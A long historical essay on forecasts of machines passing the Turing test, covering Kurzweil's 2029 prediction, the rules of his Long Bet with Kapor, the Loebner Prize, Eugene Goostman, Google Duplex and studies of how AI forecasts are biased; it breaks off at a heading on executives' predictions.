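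He based the timetable on more exponential growth. According to AI Impacts, he wrote in his 2005 book that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that successful models followed soon after the data. In 2002 he claimed that scientists had already reverse engineered two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. If that number had also doubled every year, it would have gone from 24 to, say, 300 in less than four years. Kurzweil allowed more than twenty, so he can't have expected understanding to grow as fast as data, and he gave no separate estimate of how fast it would grow.

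He also argued that the brain's design must be manageable because the genome is small. After removing repetition, he put its useful information at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. The brain's connections contain about a million times more information than that, so the genome cannot list them and must instead specify a process that begins partly at random and organises itself through experience. This is a good argument against trying to program intelligence link by link, but it is a poor guide to dates, because a short program can be extremely hard to find and the genome only works inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it.

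The weak step in the forecast is therefore the one from computing speed to conversation. A computer that matches the brain's calculations per second is useful only if somebody knows how to program it. Turing's 1950 forecast had the same weakness, since he was right about memory but wrong about programming. Kurzweil did have a proposal for the programming, but it depended on neuroscience advancing as fast as he predicted.

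Engineers instead built language models, which did not require them to scan a brain or understand one region by region. They trained artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, to predict the next word in enormous collections of text. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings made the models better at conversation.

Kurzweil still got several things right. He rejected hand-written rules in favour of systems that learn patterns, when many people still equated AI with expert systems. He thought that cheap computing would make this possible, and he expected machines to read all human literature and millions of websites. But he expected them to master basic language before they did this reading, whereas language models learned language by reading. If a machine passes a strict test by 2029, he will deserve more credit for trusting in computing power than for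 predicting the year, because he reached that date by assuming a brain scan that turned out to be unnecessary.

### The rules of the Long Bet

Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules, which he prepared in consultation with Kapor. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. A committee of three decides the details the rules leave open. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint a representative, and together they choose a third member whose position is between theirs. If they cannot agree, the foundation chooses the third member.

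The committee appoints three judges and three human foils, who compete with the machine at seeming human. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge chats by text with all four candidates for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The candidates may invent their life stories. The rules exclude humans with genetic or machine enhancements, as well as machines that contain biological neurons, although a machine may simulate neurons. The definition of a human also excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, even "externally", for example through a separate computer. Read literally, that could disqualify most adults in 2029, so the committee will presumably read it as a ban on outside help during the test.

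To pass, the machine has to meet two conditions:

- **Verdicts:** at least two of the three judges say that the machine is human.
- **Ranking:** each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The verdicts resemble those of a two-party test, and the ranking adds the human baseline that such a test lacks. The ranking condition is also harder to meet in the most natural case, where every judge knows that exactly one candidate is a machine and picks the one they ranked lowest. A machine that meets the ranking condition then also meets the verdict condition, because at most one judge can have ranked it last.

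Even a perfect imitation could fail. If the judges cannot tell the candidates apart and rank them at random, the machine has a 9 in 16 chance, or about 56%, of meeting the ranking condition in each trial. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules do not state how many the machine must pass. With three trials, a perfect imitation would succeed about 92% of the time if it needs one pass, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. The committee can set the required number, and that choice could decide the bet.

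The rules also leave the judges' expertise to the committee's "best judgment", even though Kurzweil had predicted in 1990 that people would claim a machine had passed on the basis of judges who knew nothing about AI. Kurzweil or any other committee member may call for a session before 2029 by providing a machine and the money, but the foundation need not run more than two of these early sessions. If no machine has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins.

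### Whether a machine can learn from books

Kapor published his case separately as *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002). He argued that people are conscious and have bodies, that they live in an environment that shapes their thinking, and that their emotions limit what they can think. A computer has no body, sense organs or feelings, so in his view it cannot have human experiences. He concluded that it could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it" who asked about them.

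This does not quite follow, because an actor can describe a war he never fought in, and the judge sees only words. Kapor therefore had to explain why a machine could not learn the words without the experience. He argued that most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to say it or ever writing it down. A machine that learned by scanning a library would therefore miss it. Kapor called such a machine an "idiot savant" and thought a judge would recognise it as easily as one recognises a human of that kind. He could imagine a computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which rewards the recall of facts, so the victory of IBM's Watson in 2011 does not count against his argument.

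Kapor also pointed to the record of AI since the 1950s. Early success at checkers and geometry had raised hopes that later work disappointed, and the expert-system companies of the 1980s had gone bust. He further objected that nobody knew whether thinking consists only of information processing, or how much it depends on the hormones that regulate emotion. He suspected that people would abandon the comparison of the brain with a computer, as they had abandoned the older comparison with a telephone switchboard.

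Kurzweil answered point by point in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002). He argued that machines would have real or virtual bodies, and that the hormone system is far simpler than the nervous system and carries much less information. He called emotion the most complex thing people do and therefore the main target of reverse engineering. On consciousness, he said that the Turing test measures performance, so a machine needs only a working model of itself and of its relations to others to pass. He agreed with Kapor about expert systems but said the machines he predicted would not use their methods.

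Kurzweil found the point about book learning the most compelling. He answered that machines would also learn by dealing with people and by watching them interact in virtual reality online. He conceded that a machine would have to defend an invented past, which is harder than remembering a real one, and that it would therefore need more than human intelligence to pass.

He finished by writing that, since the rate of progress doubles every decade, the next thirty years would be worth 140 years at the 2002 rate. That figure applies to each whole decade the rate reached only at its end (10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 10 × 8). If the rate rises smoothly, the thirty years are worth about 101. Kurzweil didn't mention the assumption behind the 140, which makes the figure more impressive but hardly affects the bet.

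Language models have since weakened Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge. They talk fluently about smells, grief and family quarrels, though they learned mainly from text, which he said a machine could not usefully do. Evidently people have written down more of their experience than he supposed, or much of it can be inferred from what they wrote. Success in a five-minute chat with an ordinary judge does not refute his claim about the smart judge, because he had in mind someone with two hours and a wish to expose the machine.

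### What the two men stood to gain

The stake is $20,000, half from each man. It goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Wired reported in May 2002 that the founders of Long Bets, the scheme under which the two men bet, wanted to make forecasters accountable by putting cash at stake. The financial pressure is weak, though, and Kurzweil and Kapor really risk only some embarrassment. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, explains that both sides must put up equal amounts, which the organisers invest until the bet ends. Each man has given away his $10,000 whatever happens (with a tax deduction, according to *Wanna Bet?*), and the result decides only who receives it. Little can be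 inferred about either man's confidence from the equal stakes, since they make sense for anyone who thinks his side has a better than even chance. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, by comparison, have put the chance of a pass under the bet's rules at 85%, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Metaculus, 2020).

Kapor had no obvious financial stake in the failure of AI. His money came from conventional software, and in 2002 the prospect of a machine passing the Turing test by 2029 posed little threat to that business.

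Kurzweil had several stakes in the success of his forecast. In the 1995 speech he demonstrated Kurzweil VOICE for Windows, his company's program for operating a computer by speech. His history of the future included a successful electronic newsletter of his own and a question-answering product that his company would launch with the research firm Gartner in 1998. The tone was playful, but listeners who believed in rapid progress were also likely customers. However, sales of the software depended on speech recognition improving within a few years, not on a machine passing the test in 2029. His books depend much more directly on the long-range dates, and his publisher now uses the 2029 forecast to advertise him.

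At the end of 2012 Kurzweil went to work for Google, and from then on his employer sold AI. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he credited his team there with the feature that suggests short replies to e-mails, and said that it has to understand the message it answers. He had settled on 2029 at least thirteen years before he joined Google, so the job cannot explain the date and could at most have given him a reason not to change it.

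Kurzweil also had a personal reason to want the dates to be early. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts that in 2009 he expected technology to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. In 2024 he told an audience that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a full year of life for every year that passed. He was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, so by his own reasoning, a twenty-year delay could mean he dies before the technology can save him. That is a stronger motive than royalties for believing in early dates, although it does not show that he reasoned badly. Later researchers checked collected forecasts to see whether forecasters in general place AI within their own lifetimes.

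## 1991–2018: contests and early announcements of a pass

Kurzweil guessed in 1990 that disputed claims of a pass would begin in the 2000s, but the first came sooner. On 8 November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston hosted a contest that its organisers billed as the first real Turing test, and the winner later advertised his program as the first to pass.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, who paid for the prize, had a doctorate in sociology and ran a New Jersey company that made brass rails, rope barriers and illuminated disco floors. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) reports that he mortgaged his house to endow the prize and, by his own account, had spent more than $200,000 on it. The Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a small non-profit in Massachusetts, administered it. The first program to pass the "full" test would earn a gold medal and $100,000, and one that passed a more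 limited test would earn a silver medal and $25,000. The best entry each year won a bronze medal and $2,000.

Shieber, a referee at the 1991 contest, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The prize committee, chaired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, believed that no program had the slightest chance in an open conversation. It therefore gave each terminal a single topic and told the ten judges, chosen for their lack of computing expertise, to avoid "trickery or guile". Six programs entered. The committee had planned for four human witnesses, but only two could take part because rented computers broke down. The committee also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven to meet the press's deadlines. The judges ranked the eight terminals from least to most human and marked where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

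On average, the judges ranked both humans above all the programs. But five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a human. Across all six programs, judges mistook a program for a human 8 times out of a possible 60. Three judges (two, by the organisers' count) took a woman who chatted about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because they thought no human would know so much about him. The breakdown probably added to the errors. The judges knew that at least two terminals were operated by humans, and since exactly two were, anyone who mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person.

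### How the programs worked

Weintraub's program was a simple variant of ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum had written in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Such programs search the user's sentence for key words, then print a stock reply attached to one of them or return the sentence with "I" and "you" exchanged. When a judge complained that Weintraub's program was being difficult and ended with "aren't you?", it replied with a question ending "aren't i?".

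Weintraub's cleverest decision was to choose "whimsical conversation" as his topic, because nonsensical replies could pass for whimsy and an occasional apt one looked like wit. Shieber compares this with Parry, the simulated paranoid patient, whose evasions psychiatrists could attribute to the illness. Another entrant in 1991 imitated a seven-year-old. *Human-Computer Conversation* describes a later rival that posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, and the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, which produced strong opinions about a couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before. Some programmers inserted random typing errors.

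Richard Wallace's program ALICE won the contest in 2000, 2001 and 2004 with a very long list of stock answers. According to Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003), the program kept no memory of earlier exchanges in a conversation. Wallace defended the design by saying that people mostly repeat stock answers too. Somebody had to write every answer in advance, so a better score could simply mean a longer list.

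### "Within 10 to 20 years"

In August 1991 the organisers told *The Guardian* they were "confident that within 10 to 20 years a system will pass" the test, which Shieber quotes as an example of overselling. They were predicting a pass between 2001 and 2011, but nobody won the gold medal in those years. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, wrote in 1992 that readers might "someday soon" have to argue with a computer about whether it should vote. Yet he had said after the contest that little progress had been made in 25 years, which gives little support to the organisers' forecast.

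Others involved were more cautious. In his opening remarks, Dennett placed the contest "at the paper airplane stage", according to The Computer Museum. Education Week (1994), whose editor was a judge at the third contest in December 1993, wrote that a machine like HAL, the talking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would take decades to build, if researchers ever managed it.

The organisers gained attention from a bold forecast, but the Cambridge Center had a financial reason to hope for slow progress. Loebner had given it $125,000, and it could keep the interest earned until a program won. By January 2003, however, the center's lawyer was offering to return the gift.

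Weintraub, who ran a small software company in Queens, gained more directly. Zimmer (1992) interviewed him over a steak in Manhattan, the day after *The Times* of London had also bought him one. When Weintraub advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test", Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf, even though the publicity might have suited the prize. Weintraub apparently withdrew the claim.

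### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's answer

Shieber argued that a technology prize works only if it has a clear purpose and the task lies just beyond what engineers can already do. Henry Kremer's prize for human-powered flight, established in 1959, met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber then imagined an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight, founded in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner puts springs on his shoes. Everyone then builds bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the wing, and twenty-five years later the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress.

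By this argument, the contest was a poor measure of AI because the judges' mistakes made the programs look better than they were, while the programs made the underlying research look worse than it was. Shieber also thought the event produced publicity rather than public understanding, citing headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel". In 1992 only three programs entered, and Weintraub won again with the same method, on the topic of "men vs. women".

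Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that a guaranteed annual award gave entrants time for long-term work, and that primitive winners would encourage others to compete. By 1997 the contest no longer restricted topics, and Loebner (2003) asked how it now differed from the test Turing had described.

It was much closer to Turing's game, but Dennett wanted programs to qualify by solving language problems, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, before they met the judges. Loebner refused, and Dennett and his committee resigned. Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to abolish the prize. Loebner replied that he would stop only when somebody won the gold medal. He argued that Minsky had in effect promised the winner $100, and began listing Minsky as a co-sponsor.

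Salon's reporter suspected that researchers disliked the contest because it exposed their old promises. That may be partly true, but Dennett's objection holds whatever his motives were. Each year the contest could show that nobody had entered a program that conversed well, but not how far off such a program was.

### Eugene Goostman

On 7 June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death, the University of Reading ran a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each took part in five sessions, one with each of five programs. In each session of this three-party test, the judge typed to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was which. Ten judges picked a program called Eugene Goostman as the human, a win rate of 33%.

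Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko had led the development of the chatbot Eugene Goostman in St Petersburg since 2001. They gave it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa who wrote English as a second language. Veselov explained that a boy that age can claim to know anything but isn't expected to know everything. His imperfect English also excused strange sentences.

The next day the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program had passed the test "for the very first time". The university counted a computer as passing if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. Turing had given that figure as a forecast for about the year 2000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News* that Turing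 never made it a condition for passing. Shieber made the same objection in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) and added that the judges had identified the program correctly almost 70% of the time.

The mistake was common. Bennie Mols, a science writer who was one of the judges, also presented 30% as Turing's criterion in Communications of the ACM, although he thought the result meant little. By that criterion alone, Weintraub's program would have passed in 1991 with 50%. Kevin Warwick, the professor who announced the 2014 result, anticipated such comparisons and stressed that his judges could talk about anything.

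Even if the result counts as a late fulfilment of Turing's forecast, it depended on a single verdict. Eugene Goostman fooled ten of 30 judges. Nine would have been exactly 30%, and the threshold in the release was more than 30%. With so few judges, a score of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%. The university also announced the best of five results. If every program had a one-in-four chance of fooling each judge, at least one of the five would exceed 30% in about two contests out of three. Eugene Goostman had scored 29% at a similar event in 2012.

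Luke Hunsberger, another judge, told Shieber that the five minutes covered both conversations together and that the system often responded slowly. He estimated that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each witness.

Kurzweil (2014), in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, disputed Warwick's description of the test as unrestricted. He argued that the boy's age and limited English were in effect restrictions, and that the five-minute limit made it easy to fool naive judges. When he chatted with the program, it kept asking where he lived after he had told it. Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it put off answering. It later told him that a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, and gave the same answer for an ant. Both men knew they were talking to a program, which makes faults easier to notice, but the judges at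 the Royal Society also knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine.

When people wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet with Kapor, he told them it was premature. *How hard should the Turing test be?* records that when the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the result settled the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all". Kurzweil deserves some credit for rejecting a claim that seemed to favour him, though the bet's written rules gave him little choice. He was less careful about his own record, writing that his first book had predicted a pass in the first half of the twenty-first century when its range ran to 2070.

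The critics did not convince everyone. WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* (2014) found their denunciations "a bit odd" and compared the program to an inferior football team that wins on penalties. The comparison is unfair because Turing did not set the 30% rule.

Warwick and the University of Reading gained worldwide publicity from the announcement. The developers won the contest, and Veselov hoped the win would increase interest in chatbots. John Barnden, a professor at the University of Birmingham, adjudicated the results independently, so there is little reason to doubt the count of ten judges, but the pass mark was the weak point.

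### Google Duplex

On 8 May 2018 Google presented Duplex, a system that telephoned restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explains that the system turned the other person's speech into text and used a neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations to produce a reply, which a synthetic voice then spoke. The system added "hmm" and "uh" while it was still processing, and sometimes paused before answering a complicated sentence. Like the typing errors of the Loebner contests, these hesitations made it seem more human. Unlike ELIZA, Duplex had to follow what people told it well enough to book a table. When a call was too difficult, it could hand over to a human operator, and Google's engineers stated that it "cannot carry out general conversations".

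Two days later John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Google's developer conference that "in the domain of making appointments, it passes the Turing test". He also said that it did not pass in general terms (Peng, 2018, *Alphabet Chairman*). Hennessy called the achievement an indication of what was coming but gave no date. Engadget's headline, *Pretty sure Google's new talking AI just beat the Turing test* (2018), omitted the restriction to making appointments.

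Limiting the conversation to appointments removes most of what makes the Turing test hard. A receptionist asks mostly about the day, the time and the number of guests. The receptionist has no reason to suspect a machine, does not compare the caller with a second witness and never gives a verdict. Duplex therefore had no win rate, and a receptionist's failure to notice it shows only that it sounded natural on a routine call.

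Shieber argued in 1994 that a narrow task with a measurable result was a sensible way to evaluate language systems. For Duplex, the natural measure would be the share of bookings it completed without help. Leviathan and Matias said it completed "the majority" but gave no figure.

Google stood to gain from the claim because it planned to start testing Duplex in its Assistant product that summer. Hennessy chaired Google's parent company and was speaking at Google's own event. The public evidence was recordings Google had selected, and neither Hennessy nor the engineers cited a test by anyone outside Google.

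## 2007–2016: what studies of collected forecasts found

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 would come true just in time to prolong his own life, but a single case could be a coincidence. From 2007 onwards, several writers collected dozens of forecasts and looked for habits that forecasters share. Most of these forecasts are about human-level AI, but some are about the Turing test.

### The Maes–Garreau law

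Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They expected the technology to arrive shortly before they were likely to die. In 1993 she gave a talk about this in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Her colleague Rodney Brooks later wrote that she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, and that each man's predicted date matched the year he would turn seventy.

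Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, retold the story in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He turned it into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. According to the law, "most favorable predictions about future technology" give a date within the predictor's lifetime.

The evidence for the law was thin. Maes had not written up her talk or kept the data, so Kelly relied on Brooks's summary. With a researcher's help he also collected predictions of the singularity, the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to imagine. Half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, but only if everybody lives to 100. That assumption is generous, since it lets a forty-year-old satisfy the law with any date in the next sixty years. Kelly admitted that he had not checked many other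 predictions. He also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone and so place whatever they can imagine before then, an explanation that does not involve fear of death.

Maes had made a stronger claim than Kelly did. She reported that predicted dates clustered near the end of the forecaster's life, whereas Kelly's law requires only that they fall before it, which a young forecaster's dates will often do by chance.

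### Ninety-five dates

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested Maes's idea on a much larger collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it from the literature for the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI and was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The collection contained 257 predictions made since 1950, including philosophical arguments that machines can never think. Armstrong and Sotala could interpret 95 as giving a date for human-level AI.

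Few of the 95 forecasters had written anything as convenient as a year with a 50% probability. Armstrong therefore went through the list and reduced each prediction to one "median" date by these rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- For a prediction of a somewhat weaker or stronger machine, he took the stated date and did not adjust it.

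Under these rules, Kurzweil's 1990 range of 2020 to 2070 becomes 2045. A phrase such as "within thirty years" required a judgement call, because it puts AI fifteen years away if read as a range and thirty years away if read as a deadline.

The predictions also concerned different events. Armstrong and Sotala cite Turing's paper as an example of a prediction that an AI would pass his test by 2000, but Turing forecast only that interrogators would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

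The dates turned out to be widely scattered, with gaps of fifty years between predictions common. The comparison of experts with everyone else gave these results (the standard deviations, which measure spread, come from the later summary by Armstrong and colleagues):

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of predictions | 62 | 33 |
| AI in 16 to 25 years | 21 (34%) | 13 (39%) |
| Standard deviation, ignoring dates after 2100 | 26 years | 27 years |

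The experts' dates have a standard deviation of 26 years, so whenever human-level AI arrives, they will miss by at least 26 years on average, as measured by the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight. Part of the spread comes from the sixty years over which people made the predictions and from the different machines they had in mind. Even so, somebody who picked one of these experts at random would have had little reason to rely on that expert's date.

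Armstrong and Sotala counted people as experts if they worked in AI, software development or a related field. The others were mostly journalists, writers and amateurs. Because the two groups' predictions looked so alike, Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts "brought any added value". The data are too weak for a firm conclusion. If the true shares of predictions in the 16-to-25-year range had differed by twenty percentage points, a standard statistical test on samples this size would have missed the difference about half the time. Non-experts may also get their dates from experts, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests. Nobody could compare the groups' accuracy because human-level AI had not arrived, and Armstrong and Sotala conceded that the experts might prove more accurate.

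### Testing the lifetime theory

For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. If Maes was right, the predicted dates should cluster around the year of death. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of it, which is little more than the roughly 17% expected if the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before death and the thirty years after.

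In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts, a research project on when human-level AI might arrive and what it would do, instead used the correlation between a forecaster's age and the number of years until the predicted arrival. If all forecasters expected AI on their eightieth birthday, the wait would be one year shorter for each year of age, and the correlation would be −1. The actual figure was −0.017, practically zero. A strong effect is very unlikely, but the dataset had only 65 predictions by then, so a weak one, with a true correlation of about −0.25, could still have produced this result.

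The law may still hold for copying minds into computers. AI Impacts points out that such copying would save a person from death fairly directly, whereas human-level AI would not. If so, Maes's result would be consistent with the later ones, although nobody can check hers.

AI Impacts also treats the result as evidence that wishful thinking is not a major influence on AI forecasts. This evidence is limited, because people can want AI to come early for reasons unrelated to their age. A thirty-year-old and a sixty-year-old with shares in the same company would both gain from an early date, and comparing forecasts by age would not reveal the influence of that motive. AI Impacts also proposed checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

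### Who gets into the collection

AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65 before calculating its correlation. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, first published in 2015, explains the changes. AI Impacts removed survey results, duplicates, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and predictions made within ten years of another by the same person. It also added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

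By Armstrong's method, the median date was 2030 both before and after the cuts. AI Impacts then recorded up to two dates for each forecaster: the latest year in which their statement implied AI was still unlikely and the earliest in which it implied AI was likely. The medians were 2033 and 2037. The choice of method therefore affects the median less than one might fear.

Cleaning the list could not correct for predictions that never got into print. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues mainly that people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers have more reason to publish what they write. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the rest will leave it out. A search of the books will then find only early dates, even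 though the ten writers' views were spread evenly across the century. This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from who enters a field, speaks or gets quoted, even if no individual is biased.

The list's compilers had made the problem worse. They recorded the Long Bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but left out Kapor's opposite prediction. In another case, a group had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers counted only the "within 70 years" answers, which added several 70-year forecasts to the list almost regardless of what the group as a whole believed.

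To estimate the size of the bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. Survey respondents mostly agree to take part before they see the questions, so their views on AI have less influence on whether they answer. In three of the seven comparisons, the survey date was later than the public one, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. AI Impacts puts the difference at roughly a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another. Both figures are rough because the groups were small and one set of interviews counted both as public statements and as a survey.

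AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, and that this may shift experts' dates by decades. A survey of experts cannot correct for this bias. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working specifically on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers. But these medians come from only 13 and 16 predictions, and the specialists might have been better informed as well as more hopeful.

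In 2016 Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by the social circles they came from:

- Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists where they discussed the singularity.
- Twenty-three came from interviews that Alexander Kruel, who shared many of the futurists' interests, conducted in 2011 and 2012.

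Muehlhauser lists another 29 as "other", but that would bring the total to 75 forecasts. The right number is probably 19, which also fits his statement that the three circles supplied about 70% of the total.

Kruel's interviewees were varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But Kruel had asked them roughly the same questions within two years, so Muehlhauser found it tempting to treat the interviews as a single survey. The searchers were also close to the people whose forecasts they found. They worked with MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. MIRI had also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews.

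Muehlhauser suspected that searchers from the machine learning community would have found a fairly different set of forecasts. While reading for his own study, he came across several missing from the list. He also noted that the compilers had entered many forecasts without seeing the original texts, and he had often found such second-hand reports inaccurate. By 2018, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

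Large surveys have since made such lists less necessary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Such a survey is not limited to people who chose to publish a forecast, although everyone in it had still chosen to work on AI.

### "Always twenty years away"

People often joke that AI is always twenty years away, and the 95 predictions seem to fit the joke. According to Armstrong and Sotala, forecasters might favor twenty years because they get credit for working on something that will soon matter, and will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong.

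But 61 of the 95 predictions fell outside the range of 16 to 25 years, and that range was chosen partly in hindsight. In the blog post *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong checked a stereotype of 20 to 30 years, found that the data did not quite fit it, and observed that 15 to 25 years would fit better. A range adjusted to fit the data will nearly always contain a peak. His midpoint rule may have added to the peak here, since it converts "within forty years", read as a range, to twenty years.

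Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These clustered at the same number of years ahead as the rest, from which they inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that short forecasts fail sooner than long ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012 all the ten-year forecasts would have failed, along with two thirds of the twenty-year ones and one third of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year forecasts would make up half of the failures but only a third of all forecasts. So if people's habits had never changed, the failed forecasts should be shorter on average than the whole set. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found suggests, if anything, that habits did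 change.

Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of it that can have come due are wrong ones. The people who made them were too optimistic, but that doesn't mean the next person to predict human-level AI in twenty years will be wrong.

Comparing older with newer forecasts directly is more informative, but the results are mixed. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI similarly far in the future. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic, all giving times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, this would happen one time in 64. Yet Michie's 1972 survey of computer scientists shows no such optimism. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that only one respondent expected human-level AI within ten years. The survey apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so it cannot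 show exactly where opinion clustered.

Forecasters who keep predicting AI the same number of years ahead as decades pass may be ignoring what has happened in the meantime, but such forecasts can also be reasonable. Somebody who thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median date 30 years ahead, however long they have already waited. AI Impacts makes this point in general terms and takes the steady distances as only modest evidence against the forecasters.

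The joke exaggerates a real but moderate tendency in an unrepresentative collection of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone who uses such forecasts should be far less certain of the date. That uncertainty should also make people less confident that AI is more than twenty years away.

### Why expertise helps so little

In 2009, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They concluded that it depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that this learning requires immediate and accurate feedback.

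Weather forecasters get such feedback because they learn the next day whether it rained, and then they forecast again. Somebody who predicted in 2012 that human-level AI would arrive in 2035 may have to wait 23 years for a single result. Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with a list of conditions under which experts judge well or badly. The only clear advantage they found was that people expect AI forecasts to contain errors.

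Experts can partly make up for missing feedback if they can divide a problem into parts and estimate each separately, but AI researchers had no agreed way to do this. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", the progress that work and money reliably bring, from "insight", the progress that needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate grind quite well if they are not directly involved in the project. Insight is much harder to predict, and AI forecasters could not say which ideas were missing. Even mathematicians, who know exactly what the Riemann hypothesis states, seldom try to guess when somebody will prove it.

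A forecaster who relies on the growth of computing power has to show that AI needs no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often didn't do this. Kurzweil was an exception, since he expected brain scans to supply the software.

Success at a related task can also mislead experts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were confident because they had often turned complicated problems into simple models and working machines. Computers already did mathematics that only very able people could do, so there seemed no reason to expect understanding English to be much harder. The organisers had received almost no feedback about language, despite having plenty about computing.

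Experts appear to do better on narrower questions. In 2016 Grace asked AI researchers when machines would master a series of specific tasks, such as writing a high-school history essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked twelve of the dates and found six too early and six too late, most by only a little. The sample is small, and machines had not yet mastered some of the tasks when the magazine scored the dates. But many of the dates were only a few years away, and researchers could watch programs improve at similar tasks in the meantime.

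## 2022–2026: what company executives predicted

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the best-known forecasts of machine intelligence came from people who ran AI companies, invested in them or sold them chips. Machines could now converse fluently, which earlier forecasters had only imagined, and most of these executives had a large financial stake in what the machines would do next. Most forecast AGI or proposed their own tests rather than giving a date for passing the Turing test. The forecast closest to Turing's came in answer to a question about human-level AI.

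### A rumour about GPT-5

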